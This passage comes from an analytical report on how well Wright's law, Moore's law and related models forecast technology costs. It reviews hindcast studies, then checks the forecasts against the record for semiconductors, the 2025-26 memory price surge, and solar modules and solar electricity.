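| 0 | −0.33 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| +0.50 | −2.00 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

All the rows fit a perfectly smooth record equally well. In a real record, small irregularities determine which combination fits best, and it may be something like the last row. That version causes no problem while production keeps growing at its old rate, but if growth slows a little, it forecasts a rising cost.

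Nordhaus found an effect of this kind in American business productivity from 1948 to 2007. With experience alone in the regression, the learning coefficient was 0.28. When he added a time trend, it rose to 2.15, which he calls implausibly high. Experience grew by a little under 4% a year, so the second regression implies that productivity would fall by about 7% a year if experience stopped growing. Across 34 industries, the learning coefficients estimated with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.009.

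The law combining annual and earlier cumulative production has a milder version of the same problem, since the two also grow together in most industries. Its errors grew significantly faster with the horizon than those of Wright's or Goddard's law alone. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to the extra parameter. The finding concerns forecasting from short records. Experience, scale and time may all affect an industry's costs even when 15 years of data cannot separate their effects.

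### Testing the error bars

Nagy and colleagues ranked the laws but did not test whether each law's error bars were right. Farmer and Lafond ran that test for Moore's law as a random walk, using 53 technologies. They chose a very short window, five changes for every technology, to allow as many test forecasts as possible.

A series of T years gives (T − m − 1)(T − m)/2 forecasts, which is 6 for nine years of data and 2,701 for the 79-year record of American milk. The 53 series together give 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 remained after Farmer and Lafond limited the horizon to 20 years.

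The number of forecasts grows with the square of a record's length, so most of them come from a few technologies with long records. By the formula, milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts (20%), and the six longest series (milk, primary magnesium, primary aluminium, transistors, DRAM memory chips and solar modules) together account for 55%. Farmer and Lafond found that the results stay qualitatively the same when each technology gets equal weight.

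Farmer and Lafond compared the average squared error at each horizon τ with the average in the simulations. The errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the model predicts. This is evidence against long memory, in which disturbances affect later changes for so long that errors grow faster than in a random walk. They had thought long memory quite likely before running the test.

Overall, the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been if each year's shock were independent of the last (θ = 0). The remedy was to let shocks carry over from one year to the next.

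### Choosing θ

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways. The first was to average the separate estimates for each technology, leaving out eight extreme ones. The other 45 estimates had a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Weighting them by the number of forecasts gave a mean of 0.25.

The second way to estimate θ was to find the value at which simulated errors matched the real ones on average. For each candidate value, they simulated the whole set of technologies 3,000 times, hindcast the artificial data and averaged the errors. They then divided the real errors by the simulated ones at each of the 20 horizons. The average ratio was 1 when θ was 0.63.

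Farmer and Lafond tested both estimates on the shape of the error distribution as well as its size. Under the model, the rescaled errors from all technologies and horizons should together follow a single Student t distribution. Farmer and Lafond measured the gap between the real errors and that curve in three ways, and did the same for 10,000 simulated sets of errors. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with a larger gap than the real one, so a very small p-value is evidence against the model.

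| θ | Source of the value | Size of errors by horizon | p-values for the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No carry-over | Squared errors predicted about half as large as observed | Lower than for θ = 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Average of separate estimates | Predicted errors too small for 1 to 6 years, roughly acceptable beyond | 0.001, 0.002 and 0.011 |
| 0.63 | Matched to the errors | Acceptable at all horizons | 0.21, 0.16 and 0.20 |

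The test favours θ = 0.63, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value using the same errors. The test is only partly circular, because changing θ mainly moves the whole error curve up or down and does little to make its shape fit at 20 horizons at once. It was also possible that no θ below 1 would produce errors as large as the real ones.

The gap between 0.27 and 0.63 is harder to explain. If the model were exactly right and the separate estimates were reliable, the two methods should agree. Farmer and Lafond suspect the problem is the separate estimates, which are so rough that averaging may not correct them. The other possibility is that the matched value compensates for something missing from the model.

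One possible explanation is fat-tailed shocks, where very large yearly changes happen more often than under a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with such shocks and found that these raise the errors mostly at short horizons. The observed errors were also too large at long horizons, so fat tails cannot be the main explanation. They may play a small part, because even with θ = 0.63 the errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted, though still within the range of the simulations.

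A positive θ could also improve the central forecast, because a forecaster can add the part of last year's shock that is still to come. When Farmer and Lafond tried this, the best value of θ rose with the horizon, from 0.26 for one year to 0.40 for two and 0.66 for ten. The gain was only a few percent for one year, and it shrank at longer horizons because the correction is a single fixed amount while the other errors grow.

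### How much history to use

Farmer and Lafond also tested windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. A longer window would always be better if a technology's drift were constant, but a shorter one might be better if the drift changed often, because old data would be misleading.

The errors fell as the window of past changes grew, at about the rate expected if the drift is constant. Under the formula for independent shocks, going from 4 past changes to 16 should cut the typical ten-year error by about a third. Fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough for windows beyond 16. Farmer and Lafond tested windows of up to 35, for which only five technologies have enough data, and saw the same pattern.

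The hindcasts support using all the available history, which justifies basing the solar forecast on 33 changes even though most of the testing used five. Some technologies' trends changed during their records, and the hindcasts include the resulting errors, but these changes were not large or common enough to make short windows more accurate.

### Progress slower than forecast

Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for cost forecasts to be too high or too low at horizons up to 11 years. Beyond that, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than Moore's law had predicted.

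There is less evidence at long horizons. Only 20 of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a 12-year forecast made from five past changes, and only nine allow a 20-year one. Of the 121 forecasts at 20 years, 54 are for milk.

One possible explanation is that production growth slows as a technology matures, which slows the fall in cost under Wright's law but not under Moore's. This would also explain why Moore's law did relatively poorly at long horizons in Nagy and colleagues' comparison.

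### Wright's law against Moore's law as random walks

Testing that explanation directly requires both laws in the same form. Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's and Moore's laws as random walks on 51 technologies, again with windows of five changes and horizons of up to 20 years. The 51 were the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's set of 53, excluding electric ranges and DNA sequencing, which had no production data. As in the earlier comparison, the hindcasts for Wright's law used the actual later production.

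The errors from both laws were divided by the same number, the volatility of cost estimated using Moore's law. If each law's errors had been divided by the volatility estimated using that law, a law that fitted the past badly could have looked good because its expected errors were large.

The forecast errors of Moore's law and Wright's law were highly correlated. When Moore's law underestimated a cost, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law had slightly smaller errors, mainly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts. Lafond and colleagues put little weight on that difference.

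Comparing the noise under each law suggests where production data help. For titanium sponge, a raw form of titanium whose output swung widely, the standard deviation of the yearly noise is 0.099 under Moore's law and 0.075 under Wright's. For DRAM chips the two are nearly equal, at 0.383 and 0.380, and for laser diodes Wright's law does worse, with 0.227 against 0.202 for Moore's. Wright's law can therefore do better when production is irregular, but it doesn't always.

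Lafond and colleagues also tested the error bars for Wright's law. They converted each forecast error into its percentile in the distribution the model predicts. If the error bars are right, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. With ρ = 0.19 for the carry-over of shocks, the departures from an even spread were within the range that chance produced in simulations.

| | Nagy and colleagues | Farmer and Lafond | Lafond and colleagues |
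|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 62 | 53 | 51 |
| Laws | Moore's, Wright's, Goddard's and three variants | Moore's | Wright's and Moore's |
| Model | Trend lines | Random walk with drift | Random walks |
| Data for each forecast | All earlier years | Last 5 yearly changes | Last 5 yearly changes |
| Future production | Taken as known | Not needed | Taken as known |
| Main result | Wright's best, Moore's close | Errors match the model if θ = 0.63 | Wright's slightly better |

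All three studies show some sign that Moore's law is weaker at long horizons, but they draw on largely the same database, so they are not three independent findings.

### An earlier test with a very different result

Alberth (2008), in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, found that forecasts based on cumulative capacity were "vastly superior" to those based on time. The study's design probably explains this result. An earlier version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2006), describes the design but does not include the comparison with time. It used 12 technologies, ranging from gas turbines and solar modules to the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted a trend line to the first two data points, made forecasts, then added the next data point and repeated the process, producing up to 130 forecasts.

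Alberth measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production, not years. One doubling typically took two to six years, and three took six to twelve. Alberth also chose technologies that were still growing, and some had grown very fast. The data for Sony's laser diodes cover 13 doublings in 12 years.

Growth that fast usually slows. One reason is that an industry starting from almost nothing can double its experience every few months, but the same output adds a smaller percentage once the total is large. Suppose experience doubles every year for five years and every two years after that, and cost falls by 20% with each doubling. A time trend fitted to the first five years shows cost falling by 20% a year. Over the next six years, when experience doubles three times, the trend forecasts a fall to 26% of the cost at the end of year five. The experience curve forecasts 51%, which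 is correct in this example.

If experience had kept doubling every year, both methods would have forecast 51%. A sample of young industries with slowing growth would therefore favour experience curves, unlike the larger sample, whose growth was smoother. This explanation is an inference from the design, and the small number of technologies may also have contributed. Lafond and colleagues, who measured horizons in years, note that their results are closer to those of Nagy and colleagues than to Alberth's.

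Alberth also found that the experience-curve forecasts were unbiased in logarithms but too low on average in money. For example, if one cost is twice its forecast and another is half, the log errors cancel, but in money the costs are 100% above and 50% below forecast, which averages to 25% above. Giving more weight to recent data, by 10% or 20% a year, reduced the bias but generally made the forecasts more scattered. That fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories give smaller errors.

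### Tests since 2018

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of cost laws on as many technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 study that compares versions of Moore's and Wright's laws with expert forecasts for six energy technologies. It also covers an analysis in which a Lotka–Volterra model, a type biologists use for competing species, forecast more accurately than Moore's law and logistic curves. Wagenvoort and colleagues ran a much larger set of hindcasts on 120 technologies in 2026, but these forecast how widely technologies spread, not what they cost.

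### Which technologies the tests leave out

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 series because their costs did not fall significantly. Including them would have added about 1,650 forecasts, increasing the total by a quarter. Nagy and colleagues did not exclude series on this basis. Their sample includes refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond dropped and which was one of the easiest products to forecast. A product whose cost barely changes is not hard to forecast, so excluding such products does not necessarily make the errors look smaller.

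The filter matters more for the direction of the errors. It removes technologies that became cheaper for a few years and then more expensive, for which forecasts made before the reversal would have been far too optimistic. Removing them should make progress look faster relative to the forecasts, yet progress was still slower than forecasts made more than 11 years ahead. A test that kept every technology would probably have found a larger shortfall.

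The database is another source of bias because it contains technologies that researchers had already written about, often in studies of experience curves. Lafond and colleagues say it probably has a strong sample bias, but they know of no better database. Products that failed in their first few years rarely have ten years of cost data.

Chemicals and metals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies and supply about 42% of the forecasts. Many of those series, which come from the BCG book, stop before the oil crises of the 1970s raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the laws would have performed for these products during such a rise in costs.

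Farmer and Lafond checked how much the choice of technologies mattered by removing about half of them at random, 10,000 times. The errors grew with the horizon in the same way each time. But a random half of the sample is still mostly chemicals. The simulations also generate each technology's shocks separately, while the prices of real chemicals may have risen and fallen together in the 1960s. If so, the data contain fewer independent observations than the simulations assume, and the p-values are too low. This would weaken the case against θ = 0.25 more than it would weaken the model as a whole.

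Farmer and Lafond expect that the errors would be smaller if the data had constant units and consistent cost figures, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method can do.

The hindcasts are consistent with a random walk, but the records are too short to show whether it is the right model. A slightly different model, in which part of last year's whole change carries over and not just part of the shock, is also plausible for many technologies. Farmer and Lafond asked five questions about their model, and whether a random walk is the right choice was the only one they could not answer.

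They expect the true θ to differ between technologies. If it does, their error bars would be about right on average over the 53 technologies, but too wide for a technology whose shocks are unrelated from year to year and too narrow for one whose shocks are more strongly correlated than θ = 0.63 implies.

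## The record in semiconductors

Semiconductors have long records and famous forecasts, so we can test the laws on them one product at a time. Moore's forecasts of component counts held up well, but the random walk did worse on cost. Its forecasts for memory chips (DRAM) were too low in the decade after the DRAM record ends, and by 2026 the price was far outside the error bars.

People use the name Moore's law for several quantities: the number of components on a chip, clock speed, the cost of a transistor and the amount of computation a dollar buys. These improved together until about 2005 and have diverged since.

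### Components per chip

In 1965 Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double ten times in ten years, to 65,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, it doubled nine times, so the 1975 count was about half what he had expected, a small miss given that the count had grown about 500-fold.

The 1965 and 1975 counts measure slightly different things. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) points out that the 1965 count was for the cheapest design. By 1975, Moore was plotting the most complex chips, which may hold more components.

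In 1975, Moore revised his forecast to a doubling of components per chip about every two years by 1980, and predicted chips with several million components within ten years. One-megabit memory chips went on sale in the mid-1980s. Each bit needs a transistor and a capacitor, so these chips had a little over two million components, at the low end of the forecast. The popular doubling time of 18 months comes from memory chips. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, from the mid-1970s makers introduced a new generation of DRAM about every three years, and each stored four times as many bits as the last.

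The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is 27.1 doublings in 55 years, or one every 2.03 years. Doubling exactly every two years from the 4004 would have given 437 billion.

The recent counts overstate the trend, however, because Rubin consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package. Counting only one piece lengthens the average doubling time to 2.1 years, and most of that slowdown occurred in the last few years. Density, the number of transistors per unit of area, avoids this problem. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* finds that the density of Intel's processors grew in waves, rising at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for three or more. A smooth line through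 component counts does not show those pauses.

### Clock speed

Shrinking transistors used to make them faster without increasing the heat per unit area. Moore noted this possibility in 1965, and Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the rules in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. The table shows what happens when every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size and the clock speeds up to match.

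| | Voltage falls in step | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

In the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Each faster generation would then have doubled the heat per unit of area, so designers held the clock speed roughly steady and used the extra transistors to add processor cores.

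Intel's 4004 ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a rise of about 30% a year. By 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a rise of 2.5% a year since 2004. A random walk fitted to the record up to 2004 would have given a median forecast of about 50 gigahertz for 2014. Nothing in that record indicated the slowdown, although engineers who knew the physics could foresee that heat would limit clock speeds.

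### The cost of a transistor

Farmer and Lafond's transistor series has 38 yearly costs, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Its source appears to be a 2006 retrospective by Moore, so it probably ends around 2005. With θ = 0.63, the median forecast for ten years after the series ends is 0.7% of its final cost, and the two-standard-deviation range is 0.07% to 7%.

No public series appears to continue this one, so the outcome has to be estimated from indirect evidence. A common rule of thumb, given by the market research firm VLSI Research (2006), is that a chip of the best density for its time always costs about the same to make. Each doubling of components therefore halves the cost per component. Five doublings between 2005 and 2015 would have cut that cost to about 3% of its 2005 level, which is over four times the median forecast but well inside the forecast's range.

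The rule that cost per component halves each time the number of components on a chip doubles overstates the fall in cost. In 1965, Moore predicted that the chip with the lowest cost per component would grow from 50 components to about 1,000 by 1970, while the cost of each component fell to a tenth. The number of components would double 4.3 times, but the cost of each would halve only 3.3 times, so the whole chip would cost twice as much. If chips also became more expensive to make after 2005, the true outcome was further above the median forecast.

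The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer (the silicon disc from which makers cut chips) divided by the number of working transistors on it. Each new generation fits more transistors on a wafer, but the wafer costs more because it needs more processing steps and more expensive machines. In the mid-2010s Intel maintained that density was still rising faster than wafer cost and that its cost per transistor was falling on trend. Others in the industry argued that the cost per transistor had levelled off at the 28-nanometre generation, which entered production around 2011.

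Figures for TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, could support either side. Press reports in 2022 put the price of a wafer at about $16,000 for its 5-nanometre generation and $20,000 for its 3-nanometre one, a rise of 25%. TSMC said that logic circuits would become about 60% denser but a typical chip only about 30% denser, because memory cells had almost stopped shrinking.

On those numbers, a logic transistor became 22% cheaper and the average transistor 4% cheaper over a little more than two years. The transistor series had fallen by 39% in a single year. TSMC's prices include its profit, so its costs may have moved differently, but changes in its margins would not easily explain so large a gap. The remaining dispute is over generations where the fall was small or zero, and neither side's figures match the old rate.

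### Adjusting for quality

Transistors, like television sets, have improved in ways that raw cost does not reflect. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge this but still use raw cost. Adjusting for quality changes the results for microprocessors.

Official figures showed processor prices falling much more slowly after the mid-2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found this puzzling because performance was still improving quickly. They explain that Intel used to cut the list price of an existing chip when a better one came out, but largely stopped doing so during the 2000s. The usual index follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next, so it no longer captured progress that came only in new models.

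Suppose a $300 processor stays at $300 while a new one, twice as fast, also goes on sale at $300. An index that follows existing models shows no price change, even though a buyer now gets twice the performance for the same money. Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how price varies with performance, a method that accounts for this gain, and concluded that processor prices had kept falling quickly.

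Statistical tests also show that the decline in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices sped up in 1994 and slowed again in 2001, with reasonably strong evidence of similar breaks in the trend for DRAM. A random walk with one drift for the whole period averages over these phases. A forecast made in 2005 from 38 years of data therefore projected the rapid price declines of the 1990s into a slower period.

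### Memory prices up to 2020

The DRAM series has 37 yearly values, a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. DRAM first went on sale in 1970, so the series cannot end before 2006. The median forecast for ten years after the series ends is 1.1% of the last cost in the series, and two standard deviations either side gives a range of 0.03% to 43%.

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* analyses a separate record, compiled by the computer scientist John McCallum, of prices from 1957 to 2018. Over the whole period the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 36% a year, which is equivalent to a drift of −0.45. From 2010 onwards it fell by only 15% a year, or 12% in a second dataset. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which draws partly on the Performance Curve Database, also found that the amount of memory a dollar buys grew almost exactly exponentially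 for many years before its growth slowed.

A price that falls 12–15% a year for ten years ends at 20–28% of its starting level. That is about 20 times the median forecast and 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations above it, which is within the forecast's error bars. Under the model, a price at least that high had roughly a one in twenty chance.

The exact starting date matters a lot. DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, an informal price list, puts memory at about $70 a gigabyte in November 2007, $20 in April 2008 and $30 in April 2010. If the forecast starts from the 2007 price, the outcome is nearer 10% of the starting level, about 1.2 standard deviations above the median.

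### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The price then rose faster than at any time in the record. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. DRAM of all kinds averaged $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, up from 20 to 30 cents before the surge. Notebookcheck (2026) reports a price of $25 for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip in August, 8.6 times the June 2016 price.

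TechSpot (2026) reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lemire found the price of memory per unit had returned to its 2007 level. The average of $1.90 per gigabit is about $15 per gigabyte, a little below the $20 to $26 on the DigiPen list for 2008, so the two sources roughly agree.

The table compares these outcomes with what the random walk would have forecast from each starting date, using the drift and volatility of the DRAM series. The forecasts are for inflation-adjusted prices, but only the first outcome is adjusted. Adjusting the others would lower them by up to about 40%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

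| Period | Median forecast | Two standard deviations above | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at the pace seen after 2010 | 1.1% | 43% | 20–28% |
| June 2016 to August 2026 (DDR4 chip) | 1.1% | 43% | 860% |
| 2007 to August 2026 | 0.02% | 5% | about 100% |
| October 2025 to September 2026 (DDR5 chip) | 64% | 138% | 550% |

All figures are percentages of the starting price. Under the model, the probability that memory would cost as much in 2026 as in 2007 was two or three in a thousand. The one-year jump is more than five standard deviations above the median, which should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The chip prices are for particular months, and the yearly averages in the database would show a smaller jump, but it would still be implausible under the model. Production kept growing meanwhile, so Wright's and Goddard's laws also forecast a fall in price.

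The surge came from demand for memory in AI data centres and a fixed supply. According to the writer David Oks, cited in *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026), the three remaining large memory makers can process only so many wafers. They divide these between ordinary memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that AI chips use. HBM's share of the wafers was 2% until recently and should reach 20% by the end of 2026. That leaves 18% fewer wafers for computers and phones, whose makers have few ways to use less memory.

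TechRadar's figures show that little of the increase reflects the cost of production. According to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but the quantity shipped rose by about 4%. The technology was still improving. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a wafer made with the latest DRAM process (1c) yields about 70% more bits than one made with the 1a process, if the same share of chips works. The two processes are about four years apart, so at a constant cost per wafer, cost per bit would have fallen by 12% a year, close to the rate at which prices fell after 2010.

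Memory prices therefore seem to reflect both lasting improvements in production and a margin that rises during shortages and falls during gluts. SemiAnalysis points out that the supply of bits can keep growing well into a downturn, which pushes prices down further.

The random walk treats the whole jump as permanent. Starting from $48, its median forecast for the DDR5 chip falls by 36% a year and returns to the October 2025 price only in mid-2030. A forecaster who separated margin from cost would expect a sharper fall at some point, but would not know when. Industry forecasters do not expect one soon. TrendForce, another market research firm, expects contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*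 (2026) reports the firm's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further rise of 8–31%. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three makers, expects demand to exceed supply even beyond 2030, though the company profits from high prices and is not a neutral forecaster.

### Computation per dollar and AI chips

Progress in computation per dollar has slowed less than progress in clock speed or cost per transistor, because designers can use extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Graphics processors and the AI chips descended from them are built for parallel work.

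The rate of improvement depends on the period. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) found that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over long spans. The essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a superexponential curve to computation per dollar since the early twentieth century. The curve's current doubling time is 0.93 years, whereas recent studies of graphics processors find doubling times of more than two years.

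Over ten years, a doubling every two years multiplies computation per dollar by 32, and a doubling every 0.93 years multiplies it by about 1,700. The essay reconciles the two figures by treating each type of hardware, such as the graphics processor, as an S-curve that slows down until another type replaces it, so that a study of one type covers only the slow part. This may well describe the past, but a forecast for the next ten years also needs the date of the next replacement, which the curve does not give. The accelerating curve also has an extra parameter, and extra parameters made long-range forecasts worse in the hindcasts on 62 technologies.

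The unit is also hard to define for AI chips. Makers quote operations per second, and part of the gain over the past decade came from using numbers with fewer digits, which suit AI models but not all other calculations. AI chips must also move data in and out of memory. Between 2023 and 2025 the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose by about 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory was still getting cheaper.

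TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's Rubin would cost between $6,900 and $12,700 per processor. Cheaper logic cannot offset rising memory costs for long, so a trend in operations per dollar may overstate how fast the cost of useful computation falls.

### Learning in chip factories

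The experience curve fitted to the DRAM series has an exponent of −0.68, which corresponds to a learning rate of 38%. The rate for transistors is 44%. Both are much higher than the typical industrial figure, but studies that use data from within the industry find lower learning rates.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used firm-level data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from a unit it made itself as from a unit made by another firm, and knowledge passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. Little of this knowledge carried over from one generation of chip to the next.

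Within a generation, much of this learning consists of raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Moore wrote in 1965 that no fundamental obstacle prevented yields of 100% and that only engineering effort was needed. A factory that raises its yield from 45% to 90% halves the cost of a working chip without changing the design. It can do so only once per generation, and if the next generation starts again from a low yield, this kind of learning can't sustain a 40-year decline in costs. Most of the decline must then come from moving between generations, which depends on research and new equipment.

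Experience in DRAM grew by 0.634 a year in log terms, so the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow measured would lower log cost by roughly 0.20 a year, but log cost fell by 0.45 a year. Learning would therefore account for less than half of the fall even if all of it carried over between generations, and Irwin and Klenow found that most of it did not.

More recent estimates of learning are lower still. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) estimated a model of contract chipmaking and concluded that learning by doing exists but is smaller than people commonly believe. They also found large spillovers between countries, which they attribute partly to chip designers who work with factories abroad. They call these estimates preliminary. For a government that subsidises chip factories, the two studies imply that production would lower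 costs somewhat, that foreign firms would share the benefit, and that a forecast based on the fitted 38% would greatly overestimate the fall in costs.

### Did the industry make the law come true?

Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes the law as an observation, not a law of nature. Some people think it held because the industry believed in it. The abstract of a 2006 reprint of Moore's article calls the law "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

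The argument has a plausible mechanism. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials, design software and factories, from different companies that must all be ready at about the same time. A company gains little by finishing early and loses its customers if it finishes late. From the 1990s until 2016 the industry published roadmaps that set out, years ahead, what each generation would require and when. Companies could then all aim for the same date, which came from extending Moore's trend.

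Coordination around shared targets can explain only part of this record. Moore's first forecast was accurate to within one doubling over a decade when there were no roadmaps and, at the start, no established law to follow. Dozens of other technologies in the database improved exponentially without such coordination. Shared targets also failed when physical limits prevented them from being met. Intel expected the Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but it stopped at 3.8.

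Cost volatility is another test. If companies worked to a common schedule and caught up after delays, their costs should have been less volatile than those of other technologies that improved as fast. This was true of transistors, whose volatility is well below the value implied by Farmer and Lafond's fitted line. But DRAM makers worked to the same roadmaps, and the measured volatility of DRAM costs is 0.38, close to the 0.36 that the line implies. Swings in memory margins may hide a steady schedule, so the comparison does not rule out the argument. The roadmaps could not make smaller transistors possible, so their most likely effect was to keep the industry to a schedule that the technology allowed.

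Such a schedule would also call for a different forecasting model. When companies work to catch up with published targets, a delay one year leads to faster progress the next, so shocks fade as they do in a trend-stationary model. Error bars from the random walk would then be too wide for as long as the industry could keep to the schedule, and would not indicate when it no longer could.

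## The record in solar power, batteries and other energy technologies

Forecasters published several predictions for energy technologies, with ranges, before anyone knew the outcome. Solar modules became cheaper than in the median forecasts, partly because makers sold them at a loss. The costs of solar electricity, wind electricity and batteries fell a little more slowly than in the most recent forecasts, but stayed well within the forecast ranges.

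The outcome is the price per watt for modules and the price per kilowatt-hour of storage for batteries. For electricity, it is the levelised cost, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, with later years discounted. Higher interest rates can therefore raise the levelised cost even if the equipment gets cheaper. Most of the figures below come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, and BloombergNEF, a research firm. General prices in the United States rose by about 37% between 2013 and 2025, and by about 23% between 2020 and 2025, so older forecasts need adjusting for inflation before comparison.

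### Solar modules

The formula Farmer and Lafond used to forecast solar module prices for 2030 gives a median of $0.25 a watt for 2025 in 2013 dollars, or $0.34 in 2025 dollars, starting from $0.82 in 2013. Actual prices varied by country. Chinese factories sold modules for export at roughly $0.10 a watt in 2024 and 2025, while buyers in the United States, which taxes imported modules, paid around $0.28.

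| Module price in 2025, in 2025 dollars per watt | With carry-over of shocks (θ = 0.63) | Without (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $0.34 | $0.34 |
| Range of two standard deviations | $0.07 to $1.74 | $0.10 to $1.14 |
| Position of the Chinese price ($0.10) | 1.5 standard deviations below | 2.0 below |
| Position of the American price ($0.28) | 0.2 below | 0.3 below |

Both prices fall well within the wider range, but the Chinese price is on the lower edge of the narrower one. This agrees with the hindcasts, in which error bars calculated without carry-over were too narrow. It is only one outcome, though, and under the wider range a price this far from the median would occur about one time in seven.

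The cost of solar electricity provides a rough check on the upper limits in the table. Way and colleagues assume that plants produce 18% of their maximum output on average worldwide, so one watt of capacity generates 1.58 kilowatt-hours a year. At the 2025 average levelised cost of 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 7 cents a year. Over 25 years at 5% interest, 7 cents a year pays for a plant costing at most $0.98 a watt, including upkeep. Way and colleagues take a whole system to cost 2.5 times as much as its modules, which would put the average module below $0.40 a watt. Both upper limits are therefore far above actual costs.

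Lafond and colleagues used Wright's law to forecast solar module prices up to 2025. Their price series appears to end in 2016, when a module cost around $0.50 a watt, or $0.66 in 2025 dollars. With log cost falling by 0.121 a year, the median forecast for 2025 is $0.22 a watt, and the 95% range is about $0.07 to $0.66. The Chinese and American prices are both within that range.

That forecast assumed that experience would keep growing by 37% a year, or about 17-fold in nine years. Lafond and colleagues noted that most experts expected solar growth to slow, and it did. Although the world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025 alone, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, total capacity grew only about eightfold from 2016 to 2025. With eightfold growth, Wright's law gives a median forecast of $0.30, and the Chinese price is two standard deviations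 below it. Slower production growth should have slowed the fall in price, but Chinese modules became cheaper than the original forecast.

### Solar electricity

Nagy and colleagues used data on residential solar systems from 1977 to 2009 to forecast an electricity cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the typical error of such forecasts and are not 95% intervals.

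IRENA's averages are for large solar plants, and Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from these at about two-thirds of the residential cost. Scaled by that ratio, their forecast for 2020 is 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. IRENA's average for that year was 5.7 cents. If the forecast is in dollars of around 2010, the comparable figure is about 4.8 cents, which is about 20% above the central forecast and well inside the range.

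The forecast for 2030 will be harder to meet. Two-thirds of 2 cents is about 1.9 cents in 2025 dollars, so the cost would have to fall by 15% a year from its 2025 level of 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. But it has barely changed since 2023. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that the cost of solar stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour from 2024 to 2025, while PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports a rise from $43. If the cost doesn't change, it will still be within the range for 2030, which extends to about 10.6 cents in 2025 dollars.

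Cheaper solar plants do not always produce cheaper electricity. According to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the cost of building solar plants fell by more than 10% in 2024, but the levelised cost of their electricity rose by 0.6%. The agency attributes the difference to financing costs, how much the plants generate and changes in where developers build them. A learning rate estimated by fitting Wright's law to levelised cost therefore also reflects past changes in interest rates.

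### Solar, wind and batteries since 2020

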